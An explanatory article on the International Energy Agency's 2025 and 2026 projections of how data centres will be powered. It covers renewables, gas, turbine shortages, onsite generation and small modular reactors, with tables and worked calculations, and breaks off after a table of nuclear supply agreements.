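# The International Energy Agency on powering data centres: renewables, gas, nuclear and grid limits

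## The report and how it counts electricity for data centres

Data centres are buildings full of computer servers that store data, run online services, and train and operate artificial intelligence (AI) models. In 2024 they used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity, around 1.5% of the world total. Their electricity use had grown by about 12% a year since 2017, more than four times as fast as total electricity use. These estimates come from *Energy and AI*, an April 2025 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which also projects which power sources will supply data centres up to 2035.

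The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris that gathers energy statistics, advises governments and publishes long-range projections. Industrialised countries founded it in 1974, after the first oil crisis, and it had 32 members when its report *Energy and AI* came out. In the report, the IEA projected that renewables would meet about half of the growth in data centres' electricity demand and that natural gas would lead in the United States. It expected the first small modular reactors, which are smaller than conventional reactors and use largely factory-made parts, to start up around 2030. It also estimated that strained grids put about a fifth of planned data centre projects at risk of delay.

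Thomas Spencer and Siddharth Singh led the writing of the report under Laura Cozzi, one of the agency's directors, and Brent Wanner led the analysis of electricity supply. The outside reviewers included academics, government officials and staff of technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI), energy companies (Chevron, TotalEnergies, Iberdrola) and equipment makers (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Hitachi Energy, Westinghouse). Some of these firms have a commercial stake in the report's conclusions, since GE Vernova and Siemens Energy sell gas turbines, Westinghouse designs reactors, and the technology companies want power quickly. The firms also know their own orders and building plans better than outsiders do, which is a good reason to consult them. The views in the report are those of the agency's secretariat.

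### Units, cases and totals

Power is the rate at which electricity flows at a given moment, and large amounts are measured in gigawatts (GW). Energy is the total that flows over a period, which the IEA gives in terawatt-hours (TWh). Drawing 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh, so the 415 TWh that data centres used in 2024 correspond to a steady draw of about 47 GW.

Announcements of new power plants usually give capacity in gigawatts, the most a plant can produce, but few plants run at that level all year. In the agency's central projection, growth in data centres leads to more than 320 GW of new capacity between 2024 and 2035, while the extra generation over the same period averages roughly 96 GW. About 45 GW of the new capacity is batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it.

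The report's central projection is the Base Case. Three alternative scenarios vary the pace of AI adoption, the efficiency of chips and models, and the severity of bottlenecks. The figures below come from the report and from *Energy supply for AI*, the web version of the report's supply section.

| Case | Main assumption | Consumption in 2035 | Generation in 2035 | Fossil share of added supply, 2024–2035 |
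|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base Case | Central projection | about 1,200 TWh | 1,300 TWh | 28% |
| Lift-Off | Faster uptake of AI, and action to clear energy bottlenecks | about 1,700 TWh | nearly 2,000 TWh | about 35% |
| High Efficiency | Larger efficiency gains in AI hardware and models | 20% below the Base Case | about 1,100 TWh | about 35% |
| Headwinds | Slower uptake, a weaker economy and persistent bottlenecks | about 700 TWh | 790 TWh | about 15% |

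The highest of the four cases has about two and a half times as much generation as the lowest. The mix of energy sources varies much less, with fossil fuels supplying around 40% of data centres' electricity in 2035 in every case.

The table has separate columns for consumption and generation because the agency uses both, and its totals for generation are always higher. In the Base Case, data centres' consumption rises from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030 and about 1,200 TWh in 2035. Power stations generated 460 TWh to supply them in 2024, and that figure passes 1,000 TWh by 2030 and reaches 1,300 TWh five years later. The gap is about a tenth, most likely because power stations use some of their own output and lines and transformers lose some of the rest. The agency's figures for individual fuels are parts of the generation totals, so dividing them by consumption overstates each fuel's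 share.

### The physical mix

Many technology companies buy enough renewable electricity each year to match their annual consumption, and Meta, Google and Amazon all report a renewable share of 100% on that basis. The IEA instead counts "the fuel mix of the electricity physically consumed by data centres", which covers on-site generation plus whatever fuels feed the local grid. If a data centre operator in Virginia buys the output of a solar farm in Texas, the IEA still counts the data centre as running on Virginia's mix, though the contract may well have got the solar farm built.

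On this basis, coal was the largest source of electricity for data centres in 2024, at about 30%. Renewables (mainly wind, solar and hydropower) supplied about 27%, natural gas 26% and nuclear 15%.

Nobody can trace electricity across a shared grid from one power station to one building, so any rule for assigning it is partly a convention. The agency's rule affects its projections. When a grid adds wind and solar farms for all its customers, part of their output counts as supply to data centres, including existing ones. The agency expects renewables to add 110 TWh to the supply of US data centres by 2030, mainly because wind and solar will provide a rising share of electricity in most states. A different method would assign supply according to which power stations run more, or get built, because of the new data centres. That could well give a larger share to fossil fuels in the next few years.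 The agency itself expects the new demand to raise gas and coal generation in the near term, partly because existing plants will run more.

### Regions and emissions

The global mix averages very different grids. Most of China's data centres are in the east of the country, and coal supplies about 70% of their electricity, renewables nearly 20% and nuclear close to 10%. Coal and renewables each add about 90 TWh there by 2030. Coal then declines, and renewables and nuclear together reach about 60% by 2035. In Europe, the combined share of renewables and nuclear rises to 85% by 2030. In Japan and Korea, it rises from 35% to nearly 60% over the same period. Coal remains a major source in India and Southeast Asia, though the agency expects renewables to overtake it by 2035.

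In the United States, gas is the largest source of electricity for data centres, at just over 40%, followed by renewables at 24%. The full report puts coal at around 20% and nuclear at close to 15%, but the IEA's web version swaps the two figures.

Generating electricity for data centres emitted about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024. In the Base Case, these emissions peak at around 320 million tonnes by 2030 and fall to about 300 million by 2035. They stay below 1% of global emissions throughout.

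The starting emissions figure follows almost exactly from the physical generation mix. The IEA gives average direct emissions of 960 grams per kilowatt-hour for coal plants and 390 for efficient gas plants. With coal supplying 30% of data centres' electricity and gas 26%, each kilowatt-hour they use produces about 390 grams, and 460 TWh produces 179 million tonnes. The projected average falls by about 40%, to about 230 grams, by 2035, but generation nearly triples, so emissions end the period well above where they started. Their slight decline after 2030 depends on continued growth in renewables and on reactors not yet built. In the Lift-Off Case, emissions keep rising into the early 2030s and peak at nearly one and a half times the Base Case maximum.

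### Building time, cost and emissions by source

A data centre typically takes one to two years to build, and few power sources can be built as quickly. The agency compares the options on construction time, direct emissions and levelised cost, which is the lifetime cost of building and running a plant divided by the electricity it produces. Variable sources depend on the weather, while dispatchable ones can be turned up or down on demand.

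| Source | Construction period | Type | CO₂ (g per kWh) | Levelised cost (USD per MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale solar | 1–4 years | Variable | 0 | 60 |
| Onshore wind | 2–5 years | Variable | 0 | 50 |
| Offshore wind | 3–7 years | Variable | 0 | 110 |
| Hydropower | 5–15 years | Variable (run-of-river) or dispatchable (reservoir) | 0 | 80 |
| Conventional geothermal | 3–8 years | Dispatchable | 0 | 80 |
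| New nuclear, including small reactors | 5–15 years | Dispatchable | 0 | 90 |
| Restarted nuclear | 2–5 years | Dispatchable | 0 | 60 |
| Coal | 3–6 years | Dispatchable | 960 | 80 |
| Gas, combined-cycle | 2–4 years | Dispatchable | 390 | 80 |
| Gas turbine, simple | 1–3 years | Dispatchable | 620 | 220 |
| Grid connection | 3–7 years or more | Dispatchable | 460 (world average) | – |

Only solar and simple gas turbines can take as little as one year to build, and the IEA names solar and gas turbines as the only reliable sources that developers can complete on a data centre's schedule. Onshore wind projects often take around five years because permitting is slow. Combined-cycle gas plants, which use the turbine's waste heat to drive a second, steam-powered turbine, need at least two years. Small reactors and newer kinds of geothermal plant are not yet commercial, but might take three to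 five years to build once they are.

Both of the quick options have drawbacks. Solar is cheap, but its cost here excludes the batteries a data centre would need to run on it through the night. The simple gas turbine is the most expensive source on the list and emits about 60% more per kilowatt-hour than a combined-cycle plant. Its cost of 220 dollars is probably so high because such turbines usually run for only a few hours at times of peak demand, which spreads the cost of the machine over very little output. A turbine that ran around the clock for a data centre would cost less per unit of electricity, though it would still burn more fuel than a combined-cycle plant.

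The construction periods also describe typical projects and exclude delays in obtaining equipment. This omission is large for gas, because many buyers of new turbines already faced waits of several years when the report appeared. The one to three years shown for a simple turbine is the time a developer needs once the turbine is available. Connecting to the grid is also slow, taking three to seven years or more.

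### The 2026 reports

The agency has returned to the subject three times since. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, by the same lead authors, came out in April 2026, again with reviewers from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and GE Vernova. w.media's *Data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026), a trade-press account, led with the report's finding that data centres' electricity demand grew by 17% in 2025, against 3% for electricity demand as a whole. That growth was in line with the agency's projections and brought data centres' consumption to 485 TWh. The IEA now expected them to use 950 TWh in 2030, almost the same as the 945 TWh it projected a year earlier. It judged the faster near-term scenarios less likely than before because shortages of equipment, chips and grid connections had worsened, but it saw more room for higher demand after 2030.

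The emissions projection for 2035 changed more, rising from 300 million tonnes in the 2025 Base Case to around 350 million in the April 2026 figure. Higher consumption in 2035 or a larger share of fossil fuels could produce such an increase.

The IEA's *Powering Artificial Intelligence* followed in the autumn, and on 19 November the agency published its annual flagship report, World Energy Outlook 2026. One of the outlook's main scenarios, described in the chapter *The Stated Policies Scenario* (IEA, 2026), takes account of policies that governments have firmly developed, even those not yet in force. In that scenario data centres use roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That is about 5% more than the April figure of 950 TWh, though some of the difference may be rounding. A small change would fit the rest of the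 outlook, as Evans's Carbon Brief article *IEA* (2026) found that the main scenarios had changed little in a year, despite the energy shock from the Hormuz crisis.

Press coverage concentrated on emissions. Kitson's (2026) headline was *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, and 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), on a Chinese financial news site, attributed the increase mainly to gas and coal plants. The 2025 Base Case had already projected a similar rise of 78%, from 180 to 320 million tonnes between 2024 and 2030.

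According to the same Chinese article, fewer than 100 large AI-only projects have a combined demand of 50 GW, about the peak load of the United Kingdom. At full power all year, they would use 438 TWh, more than all the world's data centres consumed in 2024.

The mix within countries shows signs of a larger shift. Estadão's *Data centers devem elevar emissões de carbono em 70% até 2030* described an outlook of heavier reliance on coal in China and on gas in the United States. Common Dreams' *Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers Set to Rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) reported that US data centres may rely on gas for 60% of their power. The 2025 report put gas at just over 40% in 2024. If the two figures measure the same thing, this is a much bigger revision than any the agency has made to its global totals.

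## Renewables: about half of the growth

In its 2025 report, the IEA projected that renewable generation for data centres would grow by 22% a year from 2024 to 2030 and meet nearly half of the growth in their electricity demand. By 2035, renewables would add more than 450 TWh and meet about half of the growth in demand since 2024.

The figures are consistent with one another. Renewables supplied about 27% of the 460 TWh generated for data centres in 2024, or 124 TWh. Growth of 22% a year for six years would multiply that by 3.3, to about 410 TWh in 2030, an increase of 285 TWh. The agency gives total generation in 2030 only as "over 1,000 TWh", but if generation keeps its 2024 ratio to consumption, the projected 945 TWh of consumption would require about 1,050 TWh. Total generation would then grow by 590 TWh, and renewables would meet 48% of that increase. Over the longer period, they supply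 450 of the 840 additional TWh, or 54%.

After 2030, renewables add about 33 TWh a year, down from 48. Their share of growth still rises, to roughly two-thirds, because data centres' demand growth slows even more. The agency expects renewables and new reactors to cover all of the growth by then.

### What "meets" means

Most of the 285 TWh comes from the general growth of wind and solar across the grid. Technology companies finance some of the new plants, and a few operators build their own beside their data centres. The agency expects renewable generation worldwide to grow by about 1,000 TWh a year to 2030, according to *IEA 2026 electricity report*, a summary by the International Institute of Refrigeration. Data centres account for about 5% of that growth.

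Because the agency assigns each data centre the mix of its local grid, the 285 TWh increase has two parts. If the renewable share stayed at 27%, higher consumption alone would add about 160 TWh. The other 125 TWh comes from the share rising to 39%, and about 55 TWh of this covers consumption that already existed in 2024. A data centre that opens in 2030 and draws the average mix would get 39% of its electricity from renewables. The figure of nearly half is the increase in renewable supply divided by the increase in total supply, and it's easy to mistake for the mix that new data centres will run on.

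A more serious objection is that an average mix doesn't show which power plants run or get built because of new demand. Suppose a grid generates 100 TWh a year, 40 from wind and solar and 60 from gas, and a new data centre uses 10 TWh. If nobody builds anything extra, the gas plants run more and produce 70 TWh. By the average mix, 36% of the data centre's electricity is renewable, although all the extra generation came from gas. Now suppose the data centre's owner pays for a 10 TWh wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built. The average mix gives a renewable share of only 45%, although gas generation over the year hasn't risen.

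The Irish Times' *AI data centre growth means more coal and gas plants, IEA says* (2025) drew nearly the opposite message from the same report. Both readings fit the agency's numbers, because gas and coal meet over 40% of the added demand to 2030. During 2024, many US utilities raised their demand forecasts, mainly because of data centres and manufacturing. By the end of that year, according to the IEA, their plans up to 2035 included 32 GW more gas capacity than a year earlier and 20 GW less wind and solar, though they still planned three times as much wind and solar (260 GW) as gas (84 GW).

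There are still good reasons to use the average. Shares calculated this way add up across all of a grid's customers. The alternative, assigning new customers the output of whatever plants run because of them, reserves the existing wind and solar for older customers only because they came first. It also requires estimating what would have happened without the data centres, which nobody can observe. And the grid's response changes over time, because developers can eventually build wind and solar farms for demand that existing gas and coal plants meet at first. The one-half figure reasonably describes the electricity data centres will use, but it is a poor guide to how much fossil generation they cause.

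### Faster and slower growth

The IEA's alternative cases give a rough idea of what would power extra demand. In the Lift-Off Case, total generation for data centres in 2035 is 45% higher than in the Base Case. Renewables add some 650 TWh, about 45% more than in the Base Case, but they provide about 46% of the growth instead of 54%. The IEA says that long connection queues hold renewables back and that fossil fuels meet most of the demand beyond what renewables can supply.

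Lift-Off needs about 590 TWh more than the Base Case in 2035. Subtracting one case's supply from the other's shows that renewables meet roughly a third of this extra demand, fossil fuels about 45%, and nuclear most of the rest. This suggests that, in the agency's modelling, extra demand draws on a dirtier mix than the Base Case average. Lift-Off also assumes more action to clear energy bottlenecks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of higher demand.

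In the slower High Efficiency and Headwinds cases, renewables meet "55% or more" of the growth. The full report gives this figure for the period to 2035, and the IEA's web version for the period to 2030. The web version is probably right, because "55% or more" fits neither case well over the period to 2035. In the High Efficiency Case, fossil fuels supply about 35% of the growth to 2035 and nuclear almost a fifth, which leaves less than half for renewables. In the Headwinds Case, the same subtraction leaves more than four-fifths.

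### Power purchase agreements

Technology companies support renewables mainly through power purchase agreements (PPAs), long-term contracts to buy a generator's electricity at an agreed price. The guaranteed income helps a developer borrow money, so a contract can make it possible to build a plant that otherwise wouldn't be built. If a wind or solar farm would have been built anyway, the contract mostly determines who can claim its output.

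By February 2025 companies had contracted nearly 120 GW of renewable capacity that was already operating. Technology companies with data centres accounted for over 30% of it, and the IEA estimates that their contracts could cover roughly 20% of data centres' consumption in 2024. They had also contracted almost 40% of a further 60 GW under development and almost 60% of 34 GW that developers had announced but not yet begun to develop. These two shares total about 44 GW and could cover around 15% of the growth in data centres' demand to 2030.

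That 15% is about 80 TWh. Even if developers complete every project and each one feeds a grid that serves data centres, the contracts would account for less than 30% of the 285 TWh that renewables add by 2030. The rest depends on governments, utilities and other customers continuing to build wind and solar.

Three-quarters of the operating capacity is in the United States, where it is mostly solar, and a fifth is in Europe. In Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, long-term contracts with data centres supported the construction of over 6 GW of solar. Such contracts are much rarer in developing economies, where regulation is often an obstacle.

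Purchases of renewable power have continued to grow. The technology sector signed around 40% of all corporate renewable power purchase agreements worldwide in 2025, according to the IEA's April 2026 report. New data centre contracts that year covered more than 40 TWh. In Europe, the yearly volume rose from 1.5 TWh in 2021 to nearly 15 TWh in 2025.

The same report puts the sector's signed contracts at almost half of its current consumption. The figure from a year earlier, 20%, was lower partly because it counted only plants already operating. Adding the 80 TWh in the 2025 pipeline and the 40 TWh signed since brings the total to about 200 TWh, or 42% of consumption in 2025. The two reports also used different databases. A further projection, that contracts will equal 50% of demand by 2027, covers only commercial data centres, not those that companies run for their own use.

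### Matching supply hour by hour

Companies that match their consumption annually count renewable electricity generated at any hour. Under hourly matching, low-emissions plants, usually in the same region, must cover consumption in every hour. Google and Microsoft aim for 100% hourly matching by 2030. They were the only two of the twenty largest data centre operators with such a target when the IEA compared them.

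The agency tested how much of a constant demand wind, solar and batteries could meet, and at what cost. It modelled over 1,000 use cases, combining eight configurations with more than 100 regions (European countries, US states and Chinese provinces). In each case the operator bought any remaining electricity from the grid at the average industrial price. The table gives average results, with the range across regions in brackets where the agency reports it.

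| Portfolio | United States | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, matched annually: share of hourly demand covered | about 40% | about 40% | about 40% |
| Onshore wind, matched annually | almost 65% (55–75%) | similar to the US | similar to the US (40–80%) |
| Wind and solar, matched annually | 70% (40–80%) | 70% (40–85%) | 65% (40–85%) |
| Cheapest mix of wind, solar, batteries and grid power | 50% (25–70%) | 80% | 70% (30% to over 90%) |
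| Cost with 80% hourly matching | USD 80 per MWh | USD 100 per MWh | USD 70 per MWh |
| Cost with nearly full hourly matching | over 50% above the grid price | under USD 150 per MWh | 5% above the grid price |

In the United States, 80% hourly matching costs about the same as buying everything from the grid, excluding fixed charges such as connection fees. It also costs about the same as annual matching with wind and solar, because without batteries a data centre has to buy more from the grid. Grid electricity is generally more expensive in Europe, so the cheapest mix there contains more renewables, even though the portfolios cost more than American ones. China has lower construction costs, which is why nearly full matching adds so little to the cost there.

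A US data centre with a steady load of 100 MW uses 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year. To match that annually with solar alone, its owner needs about 400 MW of panels, assuming they produce a quarter of their maximum output on average. The panels cover about 350 GWh of the data centre's use as it occurs. The owner buys the other 526 GWh from the grid, mostly at night, and the panels send an equal surplus to other customers during the day. At the US average of 350 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the grid purchases correspond to 184,000 tonnes a year, although the company can report 100% renewable electricity. This figure ignores any fossil generation that the surplus may displace elsewhere on the grid.

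With 80% hourly matching, grid purchases fall to 175 GWh and the emissions from them to 61,000 tonnes. The whole supply costs about 70 million dollars a year. At 99%, the data centre buys less than 9 GWh from the grid, but the annual bill exceeds 105 million dollars. Each megawatt-hour matched beyond 80% adds at least 210 dollars to the bill, and each tonne of emissions avoided costs about 600 dollars.

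The last stretch is so expensive because getting through a cloudy, windless week takes far more panels, turbines and batteries, many of which sit idle for the rest of the year. A battery that stores midday solar power for the evening, by contrast, is used almost every day. Reservoir hydropower, geothermal plants and reactors can fill the gaps left by wind and solar, and Google and Microsoft are also signing contracts for some of these sources.

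The study assumes that an operator can get all of these plants built and connected, which is a large assumption where connection queues are long. It also uses 2025 equipment costs, and the IEA did not update the results when it cited them again in April 2026. Still, the cheapest portfolio in Europe has a renewable share well above one-half, so one-half is clearly not a technical ceiling.

### The 2026 revision

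The IEA has since lowered its projection for renewables. In April 2026 it expected them to supply data centres with 360 TWh in 2030, more than 200 TWh above the current level, whereas the growth rate in its 2025 report implied 410 TWh. It still expected total supply to be just over 1,000 TWh. Counting from 2024, as the 2025 report did, renewables now provide about 236 of the 590 TWh of growth, or 40%. Gas makes up much of the difference, more than doubling to around 340 TWh.

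The April report doesn't break down supply by source for 2035, but its other figures support the same conclusion. It projects consumption of 1,193 TWh in 2035, almost the same as the projection made a year earlier, so the higher emissions projection for 2035 is probably due to a more carbon-intensive electricity mix. The extra 50 million tonnes is what efficient gas plants emit in generating about 130 TWh. If all of that generation replaced renewables, renewables would meet less than 40% of the growth to 2035. Their share may be higher, because delays to new reactors or greater use of coal could account for some of the increase in emissions.

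US policy has probably contributed. In July 2025, three months after the first report, the United States enacted a tax law that ended federal tax credits for wind and solar early. To qualify, new projects had to start construction by 4 July 2026 or be operating by the end of 2027. The deadline gave developers a reason to start early, and many of those projects should be running by 2030. The loss of the credits is likely to hurt later projects more.

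The 2026 energy crisis has had mixed effects outside the United States. The loss of nearly 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas supply led several Asian and European countries to burn more coal, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. Switching from gas to coal raises emissions but doesn't change the renewable share. Renewable generation kept expanding, and expensive gas makes wind and solar more attractive to build.

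The original projection looks weakest for the United States. The 2025 figures implied that renewables would supply about a third of US data centres' electricity in 2030. If gas instead supplies 60%, as Common Dreams reported from the latest outlook, and renewables still supply a third, only about 7% would be left for coal and nuclear, which together supplied around 35% in 2024.

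## Natural gas before 2030 and small nuclear reactors after

In the IEA's 2025 projection, natural gas adds more electricity to US data centres by 2030 than any other source. Its yearly supply grows by over 130 TWh, compared with 110 TWh for renewables. Gas already provides just over 40% of the data centres' electricity. After 2030, the agency expects small modular reactors (SMRs) to reduce the need for more gas. Both parts of the projection depend on equipment that is hard to get, since gas turbines have waiting lists of several years and no SMR yet operates commercially in the United States.

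### Why gas leads in the United States

According to the IEA, gas is appealing because the fuel is cheap and gas plants are reliable and can run near full output for most of the year. Its US cost comparison uses a gas price of 19 dollars per megawatt-hour of heat. At that price, a combined-cycle plant that turns 60% of the heat into electricity needs about 32 dollars of fuel for each megawatt-hour it sells, less than half the 80 dollars that US industrial customers pay for grid power.

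Utilities also have to cover the hours of highest demand, and in several regions their spare capacity was shrinking. They listed this among their main reasons for turning to gas, along with grid constraints and data centres' need for reliable power. The 84 GW of new gas plants in their plans to 2035 is partly meant to cover those hours. Dominion Energy, the main utility in Virginia's data centre cluster, plans 5.9 GW of gas by 2039, alongside 21 GW of low-emissions plants and 4.5 GW of batteries. Duke Energy's plan for North Carolina includes 3.6 GW of gas and 7 GW of renewables by 2035. Utilities make these plans for all their customers and revise them regularly.

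An extra 130 TWh a year is an average of 15 GW. Producing it all from new combined-cycle plants running at 85% of their maximum output would take about 17.5 GW of capacity, but existing plants can supply part of it by running for more hours. A shortage of turbines would therefore affect the projection for 2030 less than the utilities' plans for 2035. But running existing plants for longer doesn't help at peak times, because most of them are already running then.

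The agency now expects gas to supply data centres worldwide with 340 TWh in 2030, more than the 2025 figures implied. In those figures, gas and coal together added roughly 250 TWh by 2030, about 90 TWh of it from coal in China. If coal stayed flat elsewhere, gas would have reached about 280 TWh.

### The turbine shortage

Developers worldwide added nearly 110 GW of gas plants in 2002, the record year, but only about 40 GW a year after 2020, so turbine makers had little reason to expand. Three of them (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power) supply about two-thirds of the gas plants now under construction. In its 2025 report, the IEA warned that shortages of turbines, other goods and labour could push some new plants past 2030. Some developers were paying extra to move up the queue.

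Turbine orders then rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary of the April 2026 report. US buyers ordered 54 GW, a little over 40% of the world total, so the total was about 130 GW. Orders outside the United States grew by only a third, so US orders must have nearly tripled.

Data centres account for part of this. About 10% of the US orders were for plants that would supply data centres directly. Another 24 GW went to states with large or fast-growing data centre demand, though other causes also contributed to those orders. Even if all of those orders were due to data centres, they would make up less than a quarter of the world total. A slowdown in AI would probably shorten the queue but not end it.

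The leading gas turbine manufacturers can together produce 50 to 60 GW a year, so the orders placed in 2025 alone would take more than two years to fill. By July 2026, GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). The company plans to make 24 GW a year by 2028, and at that rate the backlog would take almost five years to clear. Siemens Energy had a backlog of nearly 70 GW in August and lead times of three years or more (Penrod, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*, 2026).

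Manufacturers are expanding mostly within existing factories because they remember the long slump in orders. Siemens Energy plans to raise its capacity from 17 GW in 2024 to 30 GW by 2028–2030. Its executives said in November that high demand could last through 2035, as Penrod reported in *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (2026). Among smaller suppliers, Italy's Ansaldo Energia has returned to the US market, according to Patel's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026), and Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet, plans to make 2 GW of turbines a year by 2028.

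Utilities can also get more electricity from the turbines they already have. Better blades, water injection and cooling of the intake air raise the capacity of a simple turbine by 3–10%, and the IEA estimates that such work across the US fleet could add 4 to 15 GW. Converting a simple turbine to a combined-cycle plant yields up to 50% more electricity from the same fuel. Waits for these upgrades are also growing, partly because servicing competes with new turbines for factory space.

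Many of the turbines now on order will arrive around 2030, when the agency expects reactors and renewables to start supplying all of the growth. The turbines' owners will have paid for plants that can run for decades, so gas is less likely to stop growing on the agency's schedule, even if the first small reactors are on time.

### Power plants at the data centre

Some developers plan to build gas plants at data centres because grid connections are slow. In its April 2026 report, the IEA uses project data from Global Energy Monitor, an independent research group, to count over 100 GW of such capacity worldwide, all but about 13 GW of it in the United States. Only 5.6 GW was under construction. The agency also used satellite images to track 63 of the plants, which total 50 GW.

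| Stage | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No work on site | nearly 90% | 75% |
| Site preparation | 1% | 10% |
| Buildings visible | 6% | 11% |
| Complete or nearly complete | 5% | about 5% |

About a fifth of the capacity had reached land clearing or construction by February 2026, but almost none had been completed during the year. Kauf (2026), in *Powering the Digital Economy*, a June presentation for the IEA, put the US pipeline at 47 GW. The 47 GW figure is close to the satellite survey's 50 GW, so it may cover only projects with an identifiable site.

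The agency expects 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas to be running by 2030, enough to meet 9 to 20 GW of demand. In the United States these plants could cover 6–13% of the growth in data centre capacity.

The plants need more capacity than the demand they meet because gas turbines are less reliable than data centres require. Data centres usually aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes without it a year. A gas turbine is available only 85–95% of the time because of breakdowns and maintenance. If a 1 GW data centre has ten 100 MW turbines, each available 95% of the time, all ten are available together only 60% of the time. With thirteen turbines, the data centre is still short of power for about 27 hours a year. With sixteen, that falls to three minutes.

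This simple calculation agrees with the agency's estimate that a 1 GW site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines. The amount depends on the turbines' size and reliability. Smaller turbines need less spare capacity because each failure removes less power, but they cost more per kilowatt. A 50 MW unit costs $2,500 per kilowatt, compared with $1,450 for a 300 MW unit. The site also needs a second fuel or diesel generators in case the gas pipeline fails, since that would stop the spare turbines too.

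The spare capacity makes onsite power expensive. With turbines available 85% of the time, it costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour in the United States. Even with better turbines, it costs more than grid power in much of the country. In Europe it costs $190 to $300, mainly because fuel is more expensive. A 40% efficient turbine burns $34 of gas per megawatt-hour at the US price the agency assumes, and $102 at the 2025 European price.

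Some developers will pay this because power is a small part of their costs. An AI data centre costs 40,000 to 50,000 dollars per kilowatt, including its servers. Sixteen turbines of 100 MW, at 2,000 dollars per kilowatt, add about 3,200 dollars for each kilowatt of demand, or roughly 7% of the data centre's cost. If onsite power lets the servers start a year or two earlier, the extra expense is easy to justify. But a developer who has no turbines on order may wait as long for them as for a grid connection. The agency doubts that onsite generation is generally faster for data centres.

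The largest data centre to use onsite power as its main source, in Tennessee, did so as a temporary measure. It started with more than 400 MW of gas turbines and scaled them down when a 150 MW grid connection became available.

### Why turbines need batteries

Thousands of AI chips often work in sync, so their power use can jump all at once. In one case that the IEA cites, the load of a block of servers training AI models rose from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A turbine derived from an aircraft engine, one of the fastest types, takes about five minutes to reach full output from a cold start. Once running, it can raise its output by about half its capacity per minute, so a 30 MW turbine would need about 96 seconds to go from 6 to 30 MW.

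A battery can supply the difference almost instantly. Covering the whole 24 MW gap at first, and less of it as the turbine speeds up, takes only about 0.3 MWh, so the battery needs high power but little storage. Capacitors and the backup batteries in server racks can handle the shortest swings. Operators can also smooth the load by running useless calculations on the chips, but this wastes electricity.

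A grid spreads such swings over many power plants and customers, but they can still disturb the local network. Some grid operators now limit how fast large users may change their load. Operators of shared data centres may not foresee a swing caused by a customer's work, as New Power's *Data centres need batteries, UPS and capacitors to stop load swings* noted. The agency expects the capacity of larger batteries at data centres, which can also store power for longer, to grow from 5 GW to 20–25 GW by 2030.

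### Gas prices and the Hormuz crisis

The loss of liquefied natural gas from the Middle East in 2026 raised prices. As a result, the IEA expects gas-fired generation worldwide to stay roughly flat that year and recover in 2027. The IEA published its April report on AI too early to assess the consequences for data centres.

US gas-fired power plants burn mostly domestic gas, so they don't depend on cargoes from the Gulf. Higher prices abroad can still raise their fuel costs, because US producers also export gas. Even before the crisis, a rise in US gas prices during 2025 helped increase coal generation, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*. Each extra dollar per million British thermal units, the usual US pricing unit, adds about 6 dollars to the cost of a megawatt-hour from an efficient combined-cycle plant. Data centre operators can afford that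 increase, but a utility with idle coal plants may switch fuels.

The crisis is a stronger argument against gas in importing countries. Evans reported that World Energy Outlook 2026 includes a new case in which governments respond further to the crisis and oil and gas use falls faster. But in the United States, where most of the planned gas plants for data centres are, the same interest in domestic energy favours gas.

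### How much the projection relies on small reactors

In the 2025 Base Case, nearly 20 GW of new nuclear capacity for data centres starts up between 2030 and 2035, mostly SMRs in the United States and China. At 90% of full output, 20 GW would produce 158 TWh a year, but nuclear supply seems to grow by only about 100 TWh. The April 2026 report projects nearly 120 TWh from nuclear in 2030. In 2035, nuclear supplies 16–18% of data centres' electricity in every case except Headwinds, which in the Base Case means 210 to 235 TWh. The growth may be smaller because some of the new reactors start too late to produce for the whole of 2035, and existing reactors may also supply a smaller share of the grid by then.

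In the Headwinds Case, the SMRs are not built. All of data centres' nuclear power then comes from large reactors on the grid, which supply 79 TWh, or about 10% of data centres' electricity. That is only slightly more than the present 75 TWh. Demand is also much lower in this case, so the lack of SMRs leaves a smaller gap to fill.

None of the agency's four cases combines the Base Case's demand with small modular reactors (SMRs) failing. If efficient gas plants had to replace 100 TWh of nuclear output, they would emit 39 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Data centres' emissions in 2035 would then be about 340 million tonnes instead of 300 million, and would rise after 2030 instead of falling. In April 2026 the agency still expected the first commercial SMRs to start operating around 2030.

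### Agreements, permits and construction

Figures for nuclear power and data centres often mix plans, contracts and construction. By the end of 2024, developers and technology companies had announced about 25 GW of small modular reactors (SMRs) for data centres. According to NEI Magazine, the 2025 World Energy Outlook counted 30 GW, including "expressions of interest". The total had reached 45 GW by April 2026, which the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes as a pipeline of "conditional offtake agreements". Under these agreements, companies promise to buy a reactor's output if certain conditions are met. None of the deals has firm financing yet.

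| Measure | Capacity | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| SMRs announced for data centres, end of 2024 | about 25 GW | plans and partnerships |
| Conditional agreements for SMRs, April 2026 | 45 GW | promises to buy, without firm financing |
| Firm contracts with existing reactors, 2024 to early 2026 | 7.1 GW | binding terms of up to 25 years |
| Reactors of all sizes under construction worldwide, 2025 | over 70 GW | building work, mostly unrelated to data centres |

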